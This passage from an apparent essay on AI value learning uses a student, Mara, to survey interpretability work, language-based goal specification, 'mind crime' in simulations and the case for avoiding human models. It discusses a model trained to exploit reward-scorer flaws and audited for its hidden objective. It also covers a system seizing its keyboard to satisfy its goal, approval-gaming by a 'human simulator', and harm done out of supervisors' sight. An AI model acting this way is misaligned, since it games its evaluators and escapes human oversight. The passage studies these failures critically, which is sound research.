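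*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence of convergence. As vision and language models became more capable, they became more alike in which things they represented as similar, even though one group was trained on images and the other on text. The match was still only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap is noise. Humans also produced or selected much of the data, which makes human concepts more likely to appear.

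Other experiments show accurate models using unfamiliar concepts. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) found that standard image classifiers relied so heavily on texture that they classified a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that went beyond existing human play. Four grandmasters got better at the relevant positions after studying examples. People can therefore learn an unfamiliar concept, at least when they are experts with a clear measure of success. Nobody has a comparable measure for whether a model's version of "want" treats Mara's phone evenings correctly.

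### Reading and changing what a model represents about people

Language models represent some facts about the people they talk to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained simple probes to read a user's apparent age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's internal activity. When they altered these internal values, the chatbot's answers changed to suit a different kind of user. The representation therefore meets two of the conditions for a usable component, because the researchers could find it and it affected the output. But it captured traits such as education, which don't tell an assistant what the user wants.

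Beliefs are closer to what a value learner needs. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave a model stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without the other seeing. The model linked each character to an object and its state, and looked up that link when asked what the character believed. The researchers could change the belief it attributed to the character by replacing parts of its internal activity. The stories were short and stated all the relevant facts, so tracking beliefs in them is still far from working out what a person believes from years of behaviour.

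Researchers have also looked for goals that belong to a model itself. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then challenged four teams to find its objective. Three succeeded, with methods including interpretability tools and searches of the training data, so a goal can leave traces that investigators can find. But these teams were looking for one objective that shaped the model's own behaviour, while a simulation of Mara would have to represent her goal alongside those of everyone else it can predict.

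A designer who found a signal for "Mara wants to pass" could weaken it and see whether the simulation predicts less studying. But weakening a signal for "Mara is a studious person" would have the same effect. To tell the two apart, the designer could simulate a term in which the university cancels the exam, or one in which Mara can pass only by giving a talk. If the signal represents her goal of passing, she should stop studying in the first case and practise speaking in the second, whereas if it represents studiousness, she should keep studying in both. Neither test shows whether watching videos when her phone is nearby is a lapse, so the designer still needs the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong describes.

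### Finding the goal through words

Steiner considered using language to locate the goal. He imagined training one system to compress text and observations of the world into the same internal variables, and to translate between the two. A designer could then enter a description such as "human values are satisfied". The system would convert it into a direction among those variables and choose actions that move the world in that direction.

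People already talk about each other in terms of wants and beliefs, so this might let the system see Mara as a human would, without anyone defining a planner. It might also help the system understand the gym she wants to visit or the exam she wants to pass, since language covers her surroundings too. One reader was fairly optimistic, because a system that understands an instruction should also understand that nobody wants it followed to destructive extremes.

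Steiner's own assessment was more critical. A system may learn from everyday speech how people usually describe each other, but not how they would want a powerful system to model them. The system would also search for actions that score extremely well on the chosen direction, and might find situations that fit the words but nobody would want. This is an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it.

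Another reader pointed out that the labelled text reaches the system through a physical channel. The most accurate way to predict that text is to model the keyboard it comes from, so the system could satisfy its goal by taking control of the keyboard and typing "human values are satisfied". Steiner thought the rest of the training would work against this, because a system that has learned how language normally describes the world should say that the keyboard had been seized. He was not sure this would hold with unlimited data and computing power.

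### When the simulation might be someone

A simulation detailed enough to reflect, regret and answer questions as Mara would may have experiences of its own. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls harming such simulations "mind crime". An AI system might create huge numbers of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, put them through distressing situations, and delete them afterward. The harm would happen inside the computer, where the people supervising the system might never look.

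Value learning makes this more likely because a learner compares many hypotheses. If it tests 1,000 detailed simulations of Mara on each of her 20 evenings, it simulates 20,000 evenings. If each one feels like an evening to someone, simulated students spend 20,000 evenings worrying about an exam so that an assistant can predict one of Mara's. The simulations in which she fails or falls ill may be the most informative.

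In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, proposed a test to run before any simulation. The test may return "not a person" or "don't know", but it must never return "not a person" for a person. The system would run only the programs that the test clears. The test doesn't need an exact definition of a person, because it can return "don't know" in every doubtful case. A pocket calculator would pass, but a cautious test should not clear a faithful simulation of Mara, so the learner would have to use cruder models.

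Indirect normativity reduces the problem if the AI system only reasons about the simulated person without running her, but that reasoning might need so much detail that it amounts to running parts of her life. The simulated people would also face the problem. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one reader doubted that a decent person would recreate Earth by searching through possible worlds, since the search would create terrible ones along the way. Another noted that if simulated people count equally and greatly outnumber biological ones, an AI system might reasonably put the simulated people's interests first.

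Philosophers disagree about whether a computer program can have experiences. Anyone who thinks it can't may dismiss the worry, but a designer who is unsure has a reason to avoid very detailed simulations, and that reason is separate from the arguments about predictive accuracy.

### Doing without models of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant suggest that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model humans. Such a system might work on engineering or mathematics, where people can say what they want without the system having to understand them.

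Part of their case is that people can better check the work of a system that knows nothing about them. If such a system proposes a design and people approve of it, their approval is independent evidence that the design is good. Their approval is much weaker evidence if the system has learned what people approve of, because it may have shaped the design to win approval. The human simulator passes its training by winning approval in this way.

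They also argue that a system without human models is less able to manipulate or threaten people, and less likely to create simulated people who suffer. A system with a slightly wrong model of human values could produce worse outcomes than one that ignores them, because it would be optimising for things that matter to us. Modelling people also involves modelling agents, which might lead to agents inside the system with aims of their own.

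Kumar and Garrabrant recognise that avoiding human models has large drawbacks. Many useful tasks depend on understanding people, so developers who avoid human models may fall behind those who use them. An assistant with no model of Mara could solve her physics problems but couldn't tell that her phone keeps her from starting them. A system can also learn human models without anyone intending it, because data that people produce contain information about people. Language models learn from human writing, so a developer who wanted to avoid human models would have to start with something else.
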